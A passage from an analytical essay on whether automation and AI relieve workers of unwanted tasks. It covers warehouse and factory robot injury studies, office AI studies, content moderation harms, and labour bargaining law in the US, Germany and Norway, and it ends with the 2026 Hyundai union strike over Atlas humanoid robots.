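The first is the list of tasks. Most researchers start from O*NET, which describes paid occupations and so omits housework and unpaid care. They then narrow the list, often with a language model. Shao and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether an occupation mainly involves computers, and so did Ranjit and colleagues. The second group noticed that the model's one-word answers sometimes excluded nurses and teachers, so they exempted 427 occupations from the filters by hand.

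Developers also choose what to measure. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, generally five per sector. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers also valued each task by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage.

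By that formula, a seven-hour task is worth $490 if the worker earns $70 an hour and $126 if she earns $18. Low-paid occupations can still qualify if enough people work in them, because the selection uses total wages. But the selection isn't based at all on whether workers would like to be rid of the task. The test also leaves out manual work and tasks that require people to communicate with each other.

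These choices are sensible for predicting AI's economic effects, which OpenAI built the test to do. They are more questionable if developers also use the scores to decide what to improve. A company that wanted to relieve people of bad work could weight tasks by how many people do them and how strongly those people want to stop. This would rank a tedious form that millions of clerks fill in above a financial analysis that a few thousand people enjoy.

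Training methods also influence which tasks developers automate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Whether a computer can check a task has nothing to do with whether people dislike it. But developers choose where to spend money on examples and tests, and they could spend more on dull tasks that are harder to check.

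The amount of work a product does by default also affects which tasks are automated. A marketing specialist might open a program that has already written the whole campaign, or one that waits for her ideas and then offers suggestions. Ranjit and colleagues call such design decisions a form of governance. They recommend asking the worker to write down two or three key ideas before the AI produces a draft, and letting her mark the stages she wants to do herself. She can usually ignore a default, but that is difficult if her manager has set her targets assuming that the AI writes the first draft.

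The survey also found that developers misjudge what workers want from AI systems. The 197 developers surveyed favoured polite systems, while workers wanted straightforward ones. This was the largest gap between the two groups, averaging 1.6 points on a five-point scale across the 16 sectors where it was significant. Developers who misjudge tone may also misjudge which parts of a job people want to keep, though the survey did not test that.

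When a company's marketing promises to free people from "drudgery", it is claiming on behalf of its customers' staff that some of their tasks are unfit for people, usually without saying which tasks it means or who called them drudgery. The buyer is normally the employer, so the seller gains little by asking the staff. A buyer who took the promise seriously could ask the seller for a list of the tasks and show it to the people who do them.

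### As technical limits recede

Until recently, many of these choices mattered less because AI could not do most of the tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. According to Newsroom America, that length doubled about every four months in METR's original data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. These findings do not carry over directly to office or warehouse work.

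The models are weaker at tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, this technical weakness partly protects work that requires judgement, which many people enjoy. But developers are trying to remove the weakness, and the protection doesn't result from anyone deciding that people should keep the work.

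As AI becomes able to do more tasks, what people still do will depend more on cost and deliberate choice. Falling prices could eventually help workers with bad jobs. If the system in the earlier example cost $15,000 instead of $25,000, the firm would automate the unpleasant work too, but only after automating the enjoyable work. Much of the worst work is also physical. A company can copy software for another office at little cost, but it has to build, deliver and repair a separate robot for every sewer crew.

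## What happens to the job when the unwanted task is removed?

An employer who automates a task that workers dislike still has to decide what those workers will do instead. The usual promise is better work. Refuse collection is a good test of that promise because few people doubt that lifting bins all day is hard on the body, and trucks that lift bins already exist.

### Refuse collection with a joystick

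Nakajima and colleagues use refuse collection to try out their framework for checking whether work is dull, dirty or dangerous. Users answer one main question for each word, using evidence about the physical work and the worker's dealings with other people.

| Word | What do we know about... | American refuse collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | injuries and harmful exposures? | Injury and illness rate 3.6 times the national average |
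| Dirty | the stigma attached to the job? | Prestige score of 34 out of 100 |
| Dull | routine and autonomy? | 57% continually make repetitive motions; 39% report freedom over tasks, priorities or goals |

Users of the framework also have to find out what workers like about the job. Collectors find their routes and schedules repetitive, but they enjoy the variety of tasks, the people they meet on their rounds and each other's company. New York crews have their own "house rules", which conflict with management's, and long-standing groups that help colleagues in need. Some of their autonomy is therefore informal, and the 39% may not reflect it.

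The US safety institute NIOSH recommends side-loading trucks to prevent back injuries and strains. The driver stays in the cab and uses a joystick to control a hydraulic arm that picks up and empties each bin, aided by sensors and cameras. The truck needs no other crew. Nakajima and colleagues argue that the driver loses variety and company, and may feel watched, as some collectors did when their trucks got GPS.

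These losses are inferred from how the truck works, not from a survey of drivers before and after the change. Some drivers may prefer a dry cab to a colleague's conversation. The framework also gives no way to decide how much company is worth giving up to protect someone's back. If a truck that needed three people now needs one, the other two don't get the safer job.

A city could keep the arm and reduce some of the losses. It could let drivers plan their own rounds, for example, and use the camera footage only to investigate accidents.

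### Safer factories, unhappier towns

Most studies of factory robots support the claim that they make physical work safer. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses injury records from 2005 to 2011 to compare American commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work. An extra 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 full-time workers, and by 1.75 in manufacturing. The records mostly cover hazardous industries and larger workplaces, where robots are also most likely to affect safety.

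In the same zones, that increase in robots raised deaths from drugs and alcohol by 10.5% and the number of poor mental health days people reported by 14.9%. It had no significant effect on suicide. Gihleb and colleagues suspect that pressure in the job market, and fear of it, caused the harm. The injury rate covers only people who still have jobs, while the figures on deaths and mental health cover everyone in the area. Robots can therefore make a factory safer while harming people who used to work there or who fear losing their jobs there.

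The same researchers followed individual workers in Germany, where robots were even more common. Greater exposure to robots reduced disability by 5% and the likelihood of doing highly physical work by 4%. It had no significant effect on mental health or satisfaction. German manufacturers had adopted robots without disruptive job losses, and many affected workers had retrained. This suggests that job insecurity does more harm than working beside a robot. But an earlier study of similar German data found that mental health declined, so the contrast with the United States is uncertain.

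Robots may also help people stay in work as they age. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) found that each additional robot per 1,000 American workers lowered applications for federal disability insurance by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. The fall was largest among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose. Robots may have taken over tasks that would have forced these workers out of their jobs, or a better job market may have given them less reason to apply. Carmakers installed 81% of the new robots in the period, so the result may not hold for hospitals or farms.

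By contrast, Umblijs and Østbakken (2025), in *Sick of Robots*, linked Norwegian manufacturers' robot imports to employee records and found that robots lengthened sick leave by about 1.7 days. Altindag and colleagues found more muscle and joint complaints among manual workers with routine tasks, and more injuries among the technicians who maintained the machines. Accident records can miss muscle and joint problems, because a worker whose shoulder wears out over several months may never have an accident to report.

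The effect of robots on safety also seems to depend on the conditions in which they are used. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, summarises a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries, in which a 10% increase in robot density was associated with about 2% fewer injuries. *Robots Boost Workplace Safety, But Only in High-tech and Well-protected Economies*, the researchers' own account in Social Europe, limits the benefit to those economies, which are presumably not where physical work is most dangerous.

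### The picker who no longer walks

In many Amazon warehouses, robots bring shelves to workers called pickers, who take out the items customers ordered. Pickers no longer have to walk for miles, so they can pick many more items in an hour.

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) studied 141 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020. They found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made workers miss days of work, but 77% more non-severe ones. At busy times, such as Black Friday, sprains and strains rose more in warehouses with robots than in those without, which supports the researchers' view that a faster pace caused part of the increase in non-severe injuries.

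The effect on total injuries depends on the mix before the robots arrive. A warehouse with 60 severe and 40 non-severe injuries a year would then have 36 and about 71, raising the total from 100 to about 107. For the total to fall, the warehouse would need to start with almost two severe injuries for every non-severe one. Many people would still accept a few more sprains to avoid broken bones. But an employer can make a severe injury count as non-severe by giving the worker light duties instead of time off, so the two categories don't measure pain precisely.

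Workers' accounts were mixed as well. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that the researchers read thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse staff. People who worked with robots called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work in the older warehouses. They also described targets that were in some cases two to three times as high, and more repetitive work that burned some people out and made others "zone out".

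Simple comparisons between warehouses are less informative. OnLabor cites a union-backed report in which the serious injury rate at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019 was 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54% above the rate at its other sites. In Amazon's 2022 figures, reported by GeekWire, the rate of injuries that required more than first aid was 15% lower at robotic sites, and the rate of injuries that caused lost working time was 18% lower. The years and definitions differ, and the buildings and the goods in them may differ too.

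*The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, describes Elderwand, an internal Amazon project that studied how many items a picker can safely handle. In about 2021, the project team recommended that pickers at robotic sites handle no more than 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, to protect their backs. The average was 2,398, and at some sites it could exceed 3,000. The team proposed software that would stop assigning work to anyone going too fast until they had taken a break. Amazon ran a small pilot but did not adopt the limit.

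The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint disorders by 19.1%. That is the same percentage as the cut in picks from 2,398 to 1,940, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to the number of items. The team also estimated that every extra 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the cut would lower the risk by only 3% or 4%. The pace probably matters, but the documents don't show how much.

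Amazon replied that the committee had relied on selective and outdated information. The company said the pilot had shown that the forced breaks were ineffective, and that a judge in Washington state had found no proof that its pace of work was hazardous. It also said that injuries had fallen while deliveries got faster. But Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers, so delivery speed doesn't show how fast a picker has to move.

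Amazon's injury figures are also compatible with the pattern that Burtch and colleagues found. Between 2019 and 2023, its American rate of recordable injuries fell by 28%, and its rate of lost-time injuries, which keep people off work, fell by 75%. If lost-time injuries made up more than about 37% of recordable injuries in 2019, the rate of other recordable injuries must have risen.

Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, surveyed 1,506 hourly workers about the quality of their jobs at 16 warehouses belonging to one American online retailer. Some sites used robots, some used conveyor belts, and at the rest workers pulled carts that could weigh hundreds of pounds. Workers at the robotic sites reported less say over their work, less use of skill, less support from colleagues and supervisors, and lower job satisfaction than workers at the cart sites. Their answers resembled those of the conveyor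 workers.

Workers at the sites with robots did not even rate their jobs as less physically demanding than workers at the sites with carts did. People who pull heavy carts also choose their routes and find ways to chat, although managers discourage it. The design of the robot system matters too, since among people who worked directly with robots, those confined to a small station had worse conditions than those who could walk around with the machine. The survey compared different sites instead of following the same workers through a change. But the sites had the same retailer, products and jobs, and Kowalski found little sign that the retailer had put robots in warehouses that were already worse.

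### Watching the machine

Automation also gives people new tasks. According to Eurofound's *Automation, AI and the future of work*, robots are shifting workers towards oversight, problem solving and technical support. Some of this may be the better work that employers promise. Fixing a faulty robot may well be more interesting than doing what the robot does, but it is more doubtful that overseeing one is.

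In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to notice when the machine goes wrong. But experiments had shown that people watching a screen on which hardly anything happens lose attention within about half an hour. The operator also needs more skill than before, because she handles the unusual cases, but she gets less practice. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of an automated plant could draw on skills from their days of manual control, but their successors would have no such experience. She thought the most successful systems, which seldom need help, might require the most spending on training.

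Doctors may already have lost skill in this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, the share fell to 22.4%. The drop is large enough to take seriously, though the patients may have differed between the two periods.

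An employer can avoid some of this by having people regularly do the task by hand. That costs money and brings back some of the work the machine was supposed to remove.

### Where the saved hours go in an office

Office workers who want AI to take over a task mostly hope to spend the time on something more valuable. Dillon and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 firms, in which some workers received an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours, but the researchers found no change in the amount or mix of their tasks.

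Ranganathan and Ye (2026) studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months and found that AI intensified work there. Nobody had ordered the staff to use AI. Many took on more work because AI made it possible. Product managers and designers began writing code, which engineers then had to check and correct. People also sent the AI requests during lunch or just before leaving, so they had fewer real breaks. Many said they felt more productive but no less busy.

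These findings are compatible, because the assistant in the experiment mostly shortened an existing chore, while the technology company's employees used AI to start new work. A technology company with keen staff is also an unusual workplace. In a broader survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that users saved only about 3% of their time, with no measurable effect on their pay or hours. Most put the saved time into other work. AI also created new tasks, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used it to cheat. AI agents can now do much longer tasks than the tools in these studies could, so they may save more time, but employers and workers still have to decide who benefits from it.

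AI can also make the remaining work feel duller. In four online experiments with more than 3,500 people, Wu and colleagues (2025) had some participants write something with AI and then do a different task alone. They did better work with the AI, but found the next task more boring than did people who had worked alone throughout. These were short exercises, and people may adjust over months in a job. Still, removing one dull task could make another seem worse to the worker.

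### Better paid, but fewer

Whether the remaining work pays better depends on which tasks the machine takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that a job's wage depends on how scarce the skills for its tasks are. If a machine takes the easy tasks, the rest of the job requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify and those who do can ask for higher pay. If it takes the expert tasks, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

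They tested this on American occupations over four decades, estimating the expertise in each task from how specialised the words in its description were.

| Tasks that automation removes | Wages | Employment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The less expert ones | Rise | Falls | Accounting clerks |
| The more expert ones | Fall | Rises | Inventory clerks |

Suppose a payroll office uses software to enter hours and leaves its clerks to handle disputes about tax and overtime. The clerks who understand tax law have more interesting work and a case for higher pay. Someone who can only enter hours can no longer get the job. The remaining clerks may each be better off, as the employer promised, but fewer people can make a living in the occupation.

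The warehouses that Kowalski studied illustrate the opposite case. Pickers without robots needed several weeks of training to learn how to find items in a huge building, while pickers with robots needed only an hour. Kowalski did not test whether pay fell as a result, but workers have little bargaining power when the firm can train a replacement in an hour.

Dull tasks are often easy, but some require expertise. Cataloguing books is one of these, so a librarian who gladly gave it up might weaken her position. Autor and Thompson's results are averages from before chatbots, and their measure of skill, the vocabulary of task descriptions, is indirect. But the results give workers good reason to ask what a job will pay without a tedious task before they agree to give up the task.

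### Moving the harm to somebody else

Sometimes a machine appears to remove a task that people still do out of sight. Nakajima and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which depend on remote technicians to help when they get stuck. Few people outside the companies knew about these technicians when the cars first appeared. AI companies similarly depend on data annotators, who label text and images for models to learn from.

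Content moderation shows how removing an unwanted task from one job can move harmful work to other people. Moderators decide whether to remove posts that may show child abuse, beheadings or suicide. Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 of them and found moderate to severe psychological distress in over a quarter. Those who saw disturbing material more often were more distressed, though supportive colleagues and feedback about the value of their work helped. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators. In Kenya, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were taking legal action. These diagnoses show how serious the harm can be, but claimants are not a typical sample, so the figure can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators.

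If any office task is unfit for people, screening abusive material probably is, and AI can do much of it. But someone has to label examples before a model can recognise abuse. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used a contractor in Kenya whose workers took home less than $2 an hour to label passages describing sexual abuse, murder and torture. OpenAI wanted the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT. Some of the workers said the passages had left them traumatised.

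Automation can still reduce the total harm. If annotators look at 100,000 violent videos and a model trained on their labels removes ten million, people see far fewer of them. Software can also block exact copies of a known image without anyone looking at it again. But the annotators may have worse pay and less psychological support than the moderators they replace. The work also continues, because users keep posting new kinds of material and people still have to judge unclear cases and appeals. A company that claims to have spared its moderators should also count the annotators who work for its contractors.

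Moderators do not necessarily want to be spared distressing work if it means losing their jobs. In 2025 TikTok planned to close its moderation team in Berlin, about 150 people, and replace them with AI and outside contractors. The team went on strike that July with the support of the union ver.di, which demanded three years' pay as severance and a longer notice period. One of the strikers' banners read "We trained your machines", and they wanted to be paid for it. TikTok said it was trying to work more efficiently, and has argued that automation reduces the amount of distressing footage its moderators see. If so, the remaining work would have been better, but TikTok planned to give it to the contractors.

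## What say do workers have in law and bargaining?

TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike over the terms on which the company would replace them, demanding severance pay and longer notice. Workers' power to contest the replacement itself depends on the law where they work and on how much a strike would cost their employer.

### Decisions and effects in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer to bargain with its workers' union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The employer must negotiate in good faith but need not agree. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can normally put its last offer into effect, and the union can strike unless it has agreed in a contract not to. The employer can refuse to negotiate over matters that are not terms or conditions of employment.

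In 1959 Fibreboard, a manufacturer with a plant in Emeryville, California, told the union there that it would replace the maintenance staff with a contractor's employees. The contractor expected to save money through a smaller workforce, fewer benefits and less overtime. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that the company should have bargained over the decision. The Court reasoned that the same work continued in the same plant, the change needed no new capital, and the union could have offered ways to cut labour costs. The workers got their jobs back, with back pay.

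Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wanted to limit it. He wrote that employers have no duty to bargain over decisions to invest in labour-saving machinery, which are of a different kind and "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control".

The later case, *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), involved a company that cleaned nursing homes in New York. After a fee dispute with a home in Brooklyn, it ended the contract and dismissed about 35 cleaners, who had recently voted for a union. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to end the contract. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that when a decision eliminates jobs but is based on the profitability of the business, an employer must bargain over it only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The employer must still bargain over the decision's effects,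 "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

Blackmun added in a footnote that the Court took no view on automation, and the Court has not settled the question since. An employer could argue that a robot line is the sort of investment Stewart had in mind. A union could argue that an AI system rented by the month resembles Fibreboard's contractor, because it needs little capital and does the same work in the same office.

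The difference matters to a payroll clerk whose employer wants software to correct pay errors. If the employer must bargain over the decision, her union can propose an alternative before the firm buys anything, such as fixing the timesheets that cause the errors. If the employer must bargain only over the effects, the talks cover severance, retraining and who is laid off first. An employer that skips effects bargaining risks little, because the usual remedy is limited back pay, with a minimum of two weeks.

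Only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and an employer without one has no duty to bargain. Such an employer can't easily set up a substitute either, because the National Labor Relations Act bars employers from dominating a body that deals with them over working conditions. In *Electromation* (1992), the National Labor Relations Board applied that rule to committees that an Indiana manufacturer had created to discuss matters such as absence and pay. Congress wanted to stop sham unions, but the rule also makes it hard for an American firm to have anything like a German works council.

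### Germany's test of humane work

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council is separate from the union and cannot call a strike. Its powers come from the Works Constitution Act of 1972 and vary widely by subject.

The council's strongest rights are in section 87, which lists matters on which the employer cannot act without the council's agreement. These include working hours, rules that protect health, and technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts have read the last item to cover equipment capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer bought it for, so it applies to a lot of modern software. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee makes a decision that binds the employer. The committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

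Section 90 covers more changes but gives the works council less power. An employer who plans new technical equipment, working methods or workplaces must tell the council early enough to consider its suggestions, and must discuss with it how the change will affect the work. A 2021 amendment explicitly added AI to the list. But the employer can go ahead once it has informed and consulted the council.

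Section 91 comes closest to a legal test of whether work is fit for people. It allows the council to demand a remedy if three conditions hold:

- The employer has changed the jobs, the way the work runs or the surroundings.
- The change plainly conflicts with established knowledge about designing work to suit human beings.
- It places a special burden on the employees.

The council can then ask for measures to prevent, reduce or compensate for the burden. If the employer refuses, the conciliation committee decides.

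Under these conditions, a claim that work is unfit for people must rest on research, and the word "plainly" sets a demanding threshold. The law also specifies who may complain and who rules on the complaint, but it leaves the remedy open. Suppose a German firm made the same change as Neumann's electronics plant, which increased repetitive manual work and raised the load on workers' shoulders by 14%. The works council could argue that ergonomists have long warned against short, repeated movements. The employer could answer that a 14% increase does not plainly contradict any research finding. If the council won, it might get job rotation, better workstations or extra breaks.

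The section applies only to changes, so a laundry worker whose job has been gruelling for thirty years cannot use it, and neither can a council that wants the firm to buy a machine. Its threshold is also so high that councils have more use for section 87. In 2004 the Federal Labour Court confirmed that councils have a say in how employers assess the risks of each job, and since 2013 the law has expressly included mental strain among those risks. A council can therefore insist that the employer properly assess an old and tedious task, without waiting for the employer to change it.

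Works councils cannot stop every new tool. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg rejected a council's attempt to block ChatGPT at a manufacturer. Employees used it in a browser through private accounts, so the employer could not see what they did, and the monitoring rule in section 87 did not apply. The court also found that the employer had met its duty to inform the council. The council would have had a much better case if the employer had provided the accounts and could read the logs.

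German law also distinguishes between decisions and their effects. A firm with more than 20 employees that plans a major change, such as fundamentally new production methods, must try to agree with the works council on whether and how to make it. The council cannot force an agreement on those questions, but it can force a "social plan" that sets out compensation for workers who lose by the change. German workers may therefore have no more power than American union members over whether a firm buys a robot, but a committee can make a binding decision on their compensation.

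### What Norway's metalworkers asked for

The rights in section 90 are of little use to people who cannot understand the employer's plans. The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union took up that problem in 1971, when engineering firms were introducing computers to plan production. It hired its own experts, Kristen Nygaard and Olav Terje Bergo of the Norwegian Computing Center. Nygaard had co-invented Simula, the first object-oriented programming language.

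The researchers originally planned to study the new systems and write reports for the union, but they came to think that reports would change very little. They redefined the project's results as whatever the union did because of it, locally or nationally. They then worked with local branches, whose members examined the systems in their own factories and wrote down what they wanted from those systems. The researchers also produced teaching material so that a welder could ask a systems analyst useful questions.

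Local technology agreements followed, and in 1975 the national union and employers' federations signed a general one. Employers had to explain planned computer systems early, in language that non-specialists could understand. Workers could elect a "data shop steward" to deal with such systems. The Work Environment Act of 1977 then required that employees take part in designing the systems that govern their work. It also directed employers to avoid repetitive or machine-paced work, a dozen years before the EU adopted the employer's duty to alleviate monotonous work.

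These rules gave workers knowledge and time, but no veto. Stewards were often commenting on a product that a supplier had already finished. That led Scandinavian researchers to involve workers earlier. In their UTOPIA project of 1981 to 1985, typesetters helped to specify software for laying out newspaper pages, partly by trying out mock-ups. Few office workers today have a say that early, since the firms that build AI systems may be on another continent.

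| Rule | What it covers | If the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| US, bargaining over decisions | Replacing staff with a contractor's; automation unsettled | Employer may act after a deadlock |
| US, bargaining over effects | Severance, transfers, retraining | Employer may act after a deadlock |
| Germany, section 87 | Monitoring devices, hours, health rules | Conciliation committee decides |
| Germany, section 90 | Planned equipment and methods, including AI | Employer decides |
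| Germany, section 91 | Changes that plainly conflict with humane design | Conciliation committee decides the remedy |
| Norway, 1975 agreement | Planned computer systems | Employer usually decides |

### Hyundai and the humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean carmaker, showed a new version of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The group's announcement (Boston Dynamics, 2026) described "human-centered" robots that would assist people and work with them. According to Boston Dynamics, Atlas would start by sorting parts and later move on to assembly and to heavy and repetitive work. It would enter the group's plant in the US state of Georgia by 2028, with further expansion by 2030.

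The union at Hyundai Motor responded within weeks. Its statement, quoted in Lokmat Times' *Hyundai Motor union objects to deployment of humanoid robots* (2026), said that "not a single humanoid robot" would be allowed on the production lines without an agreement between union and management. The union objected to the company deciding alone. It did not argue that carrying parts is good for people, or dispute that a robot could spare workers back strain.

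Hyundai Motor's annual pay talks began on 6 May. Lee (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* that the union added "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" to its usual demands. It also wanted a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit, more than 3 trillion won in all, and a later retirement age. Its members voted on 24 June to authorise a strike, which became legal the next day when a state mediation committee stopped trying to settle the dispute.

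News reports put support in that vote at either 92% or about 86%, and both figures are correct because they use different totals. According to *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%* (양, 2026), 34,371 of the 37,348 people who voted were in favour, which is 92% of voters and 86.65% of the union's 39,668 members. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) mistakenly gives 92% as the share of all members.

South Korean unions had also just gained wider legal grounds for a dispute like this. The "Yellow Envelope" law, in force since March 2026, extends the definition of a labour dispute to management decisions that affect working conditions. In the United States, a union might spend years in court finding out whether Atlas was a matter for bargaining.

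### Was it a strike about robots?

Yoo (2026), in *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot*, reports a partial strike at Hyundai on 15 July and calls it the first in the world's car industry to halt a plant over humanoid robots. The union said that Atlas, the humanoid robot, could not take "a single step" onto the line without workers' prior consent. A Hyundai official replied that the two sides had agreed to study and discuss the matter together and that nothing had been decided.

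There are reasons to doubt that robots were the main cause. Earlier in the summer, the national metalworkers' union, to which Hyundai's branch belongs, had already announced a general strike for that day (헤럴드경제, *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*). A week before the strike, the two sides were moving closer on pay but remained stuck on retirement age and new hiring (양, 2026, *현대차 노사, 임단협 장기화 조짐…14차 교섭 '분수령'*). They had also nearly settled a special accord on future business that included consulting the union about AI (이데일리, 2026, *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다*).

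On the other hand, Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, names robots and AI among the key issues that delayed a deal. Some of the pay demands were also about automation. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) reports talks on replacing hourly pay, which Hyundai had used for almost sixty years, with a monthly salary. If a robot takes over evening work, hourly workers lose their overtime pay, but salaried workers get the evening off at the same pay. A later retirement age also protects workers from having to leave when the lines need fewer people. Robots were probably one of several reasons for the strikes, and they made some of the older demands more urgent.

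On 21 August the union held an eight-hour strike, its first full-day stoppage in ten years. By then each worker had been on strike for 60 hours, which stopped the lines for about 120 hours because the plants run two shifts. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the loss at around 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, while Lee's August article gives more than 1 trillion won. The higher figure fits the vehicle count better, since it works out at about 42 million won (roughly $30,000) per car, while 1 trillion would mean about 18 million.

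### The August deal

Negotiators reached a tentative deal early on 25 August. According to the company's statement in The Korea Times, management and the union will be open with each other about new projects and how they are carried out, and will "jointly respond to future changes in the industry". The fullest account of the part on robots, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'* (홍, 2026), reports that the union accepted that robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) are essential to the company's competitiveness. The company will keep the union informed about new technology, and the two will work together on productivity and changes to workplace rules.

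The union had asked for a veto and a guarantee of jobs, but the reported terms contain neither. They don't define what the company must disclose, or when, and they name no committee to settle disagreements between the two sides. The company's duty resembles section 90 of the German act more than section 87. The terms also include an admission that the robots are necessary, which the company could use in any later argument.

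The union won something more definite on jobs. Hyundai will hire 200 production workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. It will also apply a later retirement age if parliament changes the law, and it dropped ten claims for damages against the union. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, describe the deal as an exchange of faster change in the factories for job security. That description seems generous, because the 500 hires equal about 1.3% of the union's membership and Hyundai could still leave a larger number of retirees unreplaced.

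Members voted on 31 August. The figures in the last column come from Choi (2026), *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*.

| | Strike vote, 24 June | Vote on the deal, 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 39,668 | 39,638 |
| Voted | 37,348 | 31,166 |
| In favour | 34,371 | 19,183 |
| Share of voters | 92.0% | 61.6% |
| Share of all members | 86.6% | 48.4% |

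These counts also show that The Korea Times added a zero when it gave the union 400,000 members.

In both votes, members had one ballot for the whole package, so the results don't show what they thought of Atlas alone. The union estimated that the package was worth about 40 million won to each member, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). A member who wanted a veto over robots might well have voted yes for the money, and one who didn't mind the robots could have voted no because the company had put off the bigger regular bonus until 2027.

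Hyundai's workers may still have more influence than the new clause gives them. The company is about to demolish and rebuild part of its Ulsan complex, and a joint Employment Stability Committee has been negotiating who moves where, who has priority for jobs at the new electric vehicle plant and who may return afterwards, 헤럴드경제 reports. The union can use that committee, and the threat of another strike, when Atlas comes to Korea. But the robots will go first to Georgia, where the workers have no union, and Hyundai will have settled most of the robots' tasks there before they reach Korea.

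### A car plant in Detroit and the East Coast docks

General Motors has defended its robots at Factory Zero, an electric vehicle plant in Detroit, on grounds of safety and ergonomics, but the local branch of the UAW has objected to them. The company may be right about stations where people hold heavy parts above their heads. But GM had announced in October 2025 that it would lay off about 1,200 people at the plant as demand for electric cars weakened, so workers there have reason to ask whether the robots serve other purposes too.

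To test the ergonomic claim, GM could give the union the injury records for each station, and the union could say where it would prefer a lifting aid or a second person. American law does little to make this exchange happen before the robots arrive. The union has a strong legal claim only when it asks about the robots' effects, so it has an incentive to fight over jobs even when some members would welcome relief from a particular task.

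Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went much further than either car union. The International Longshoremen's Association broke off talks in June 2024 over an automated gate that processed trucks at the port of Mobile, Alabama, without using its members. That October about 45,000 dockworkers struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas. The two sides agreed on a raise of about 62% over six years and postponed negotiating automation until January. In the meantime, Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly sided with the union.

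Members approved the six-year contract in February 2025 with nearly 99% in favour. It keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment if they agree on staffing with the union. According to press accounts, the deal guarantees a job for each added crane. Hyundai's union demanded similar terms in January 2026 but did not get them.

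The dockworkers are in a stronger position mainly because a strike at the ports stops goods belonging to thousands of companies, most of which cannot reroute them for long. Legal rights explain little of the difference, since the same federal act covers a dockworker in New Jersey and a car worker in Detroit.

A ban of this kind also protects a job that ruins someone's neck as firmly as one that people enjoy. West Coast dockworkers made a different bargain in 1960. Their union, to which Eric Hoffer belonged, let employers bring in machines and drop old work rules. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for earlier retirement and guaranteed income, and promised that no fully registered longshoreman would lose his job because of the change. Heavy manual work on the docks declined, and some of the savings went to the men who had done it. Casual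 workers and people who might have been hired later had no such guarantee.

### The voice that workers want

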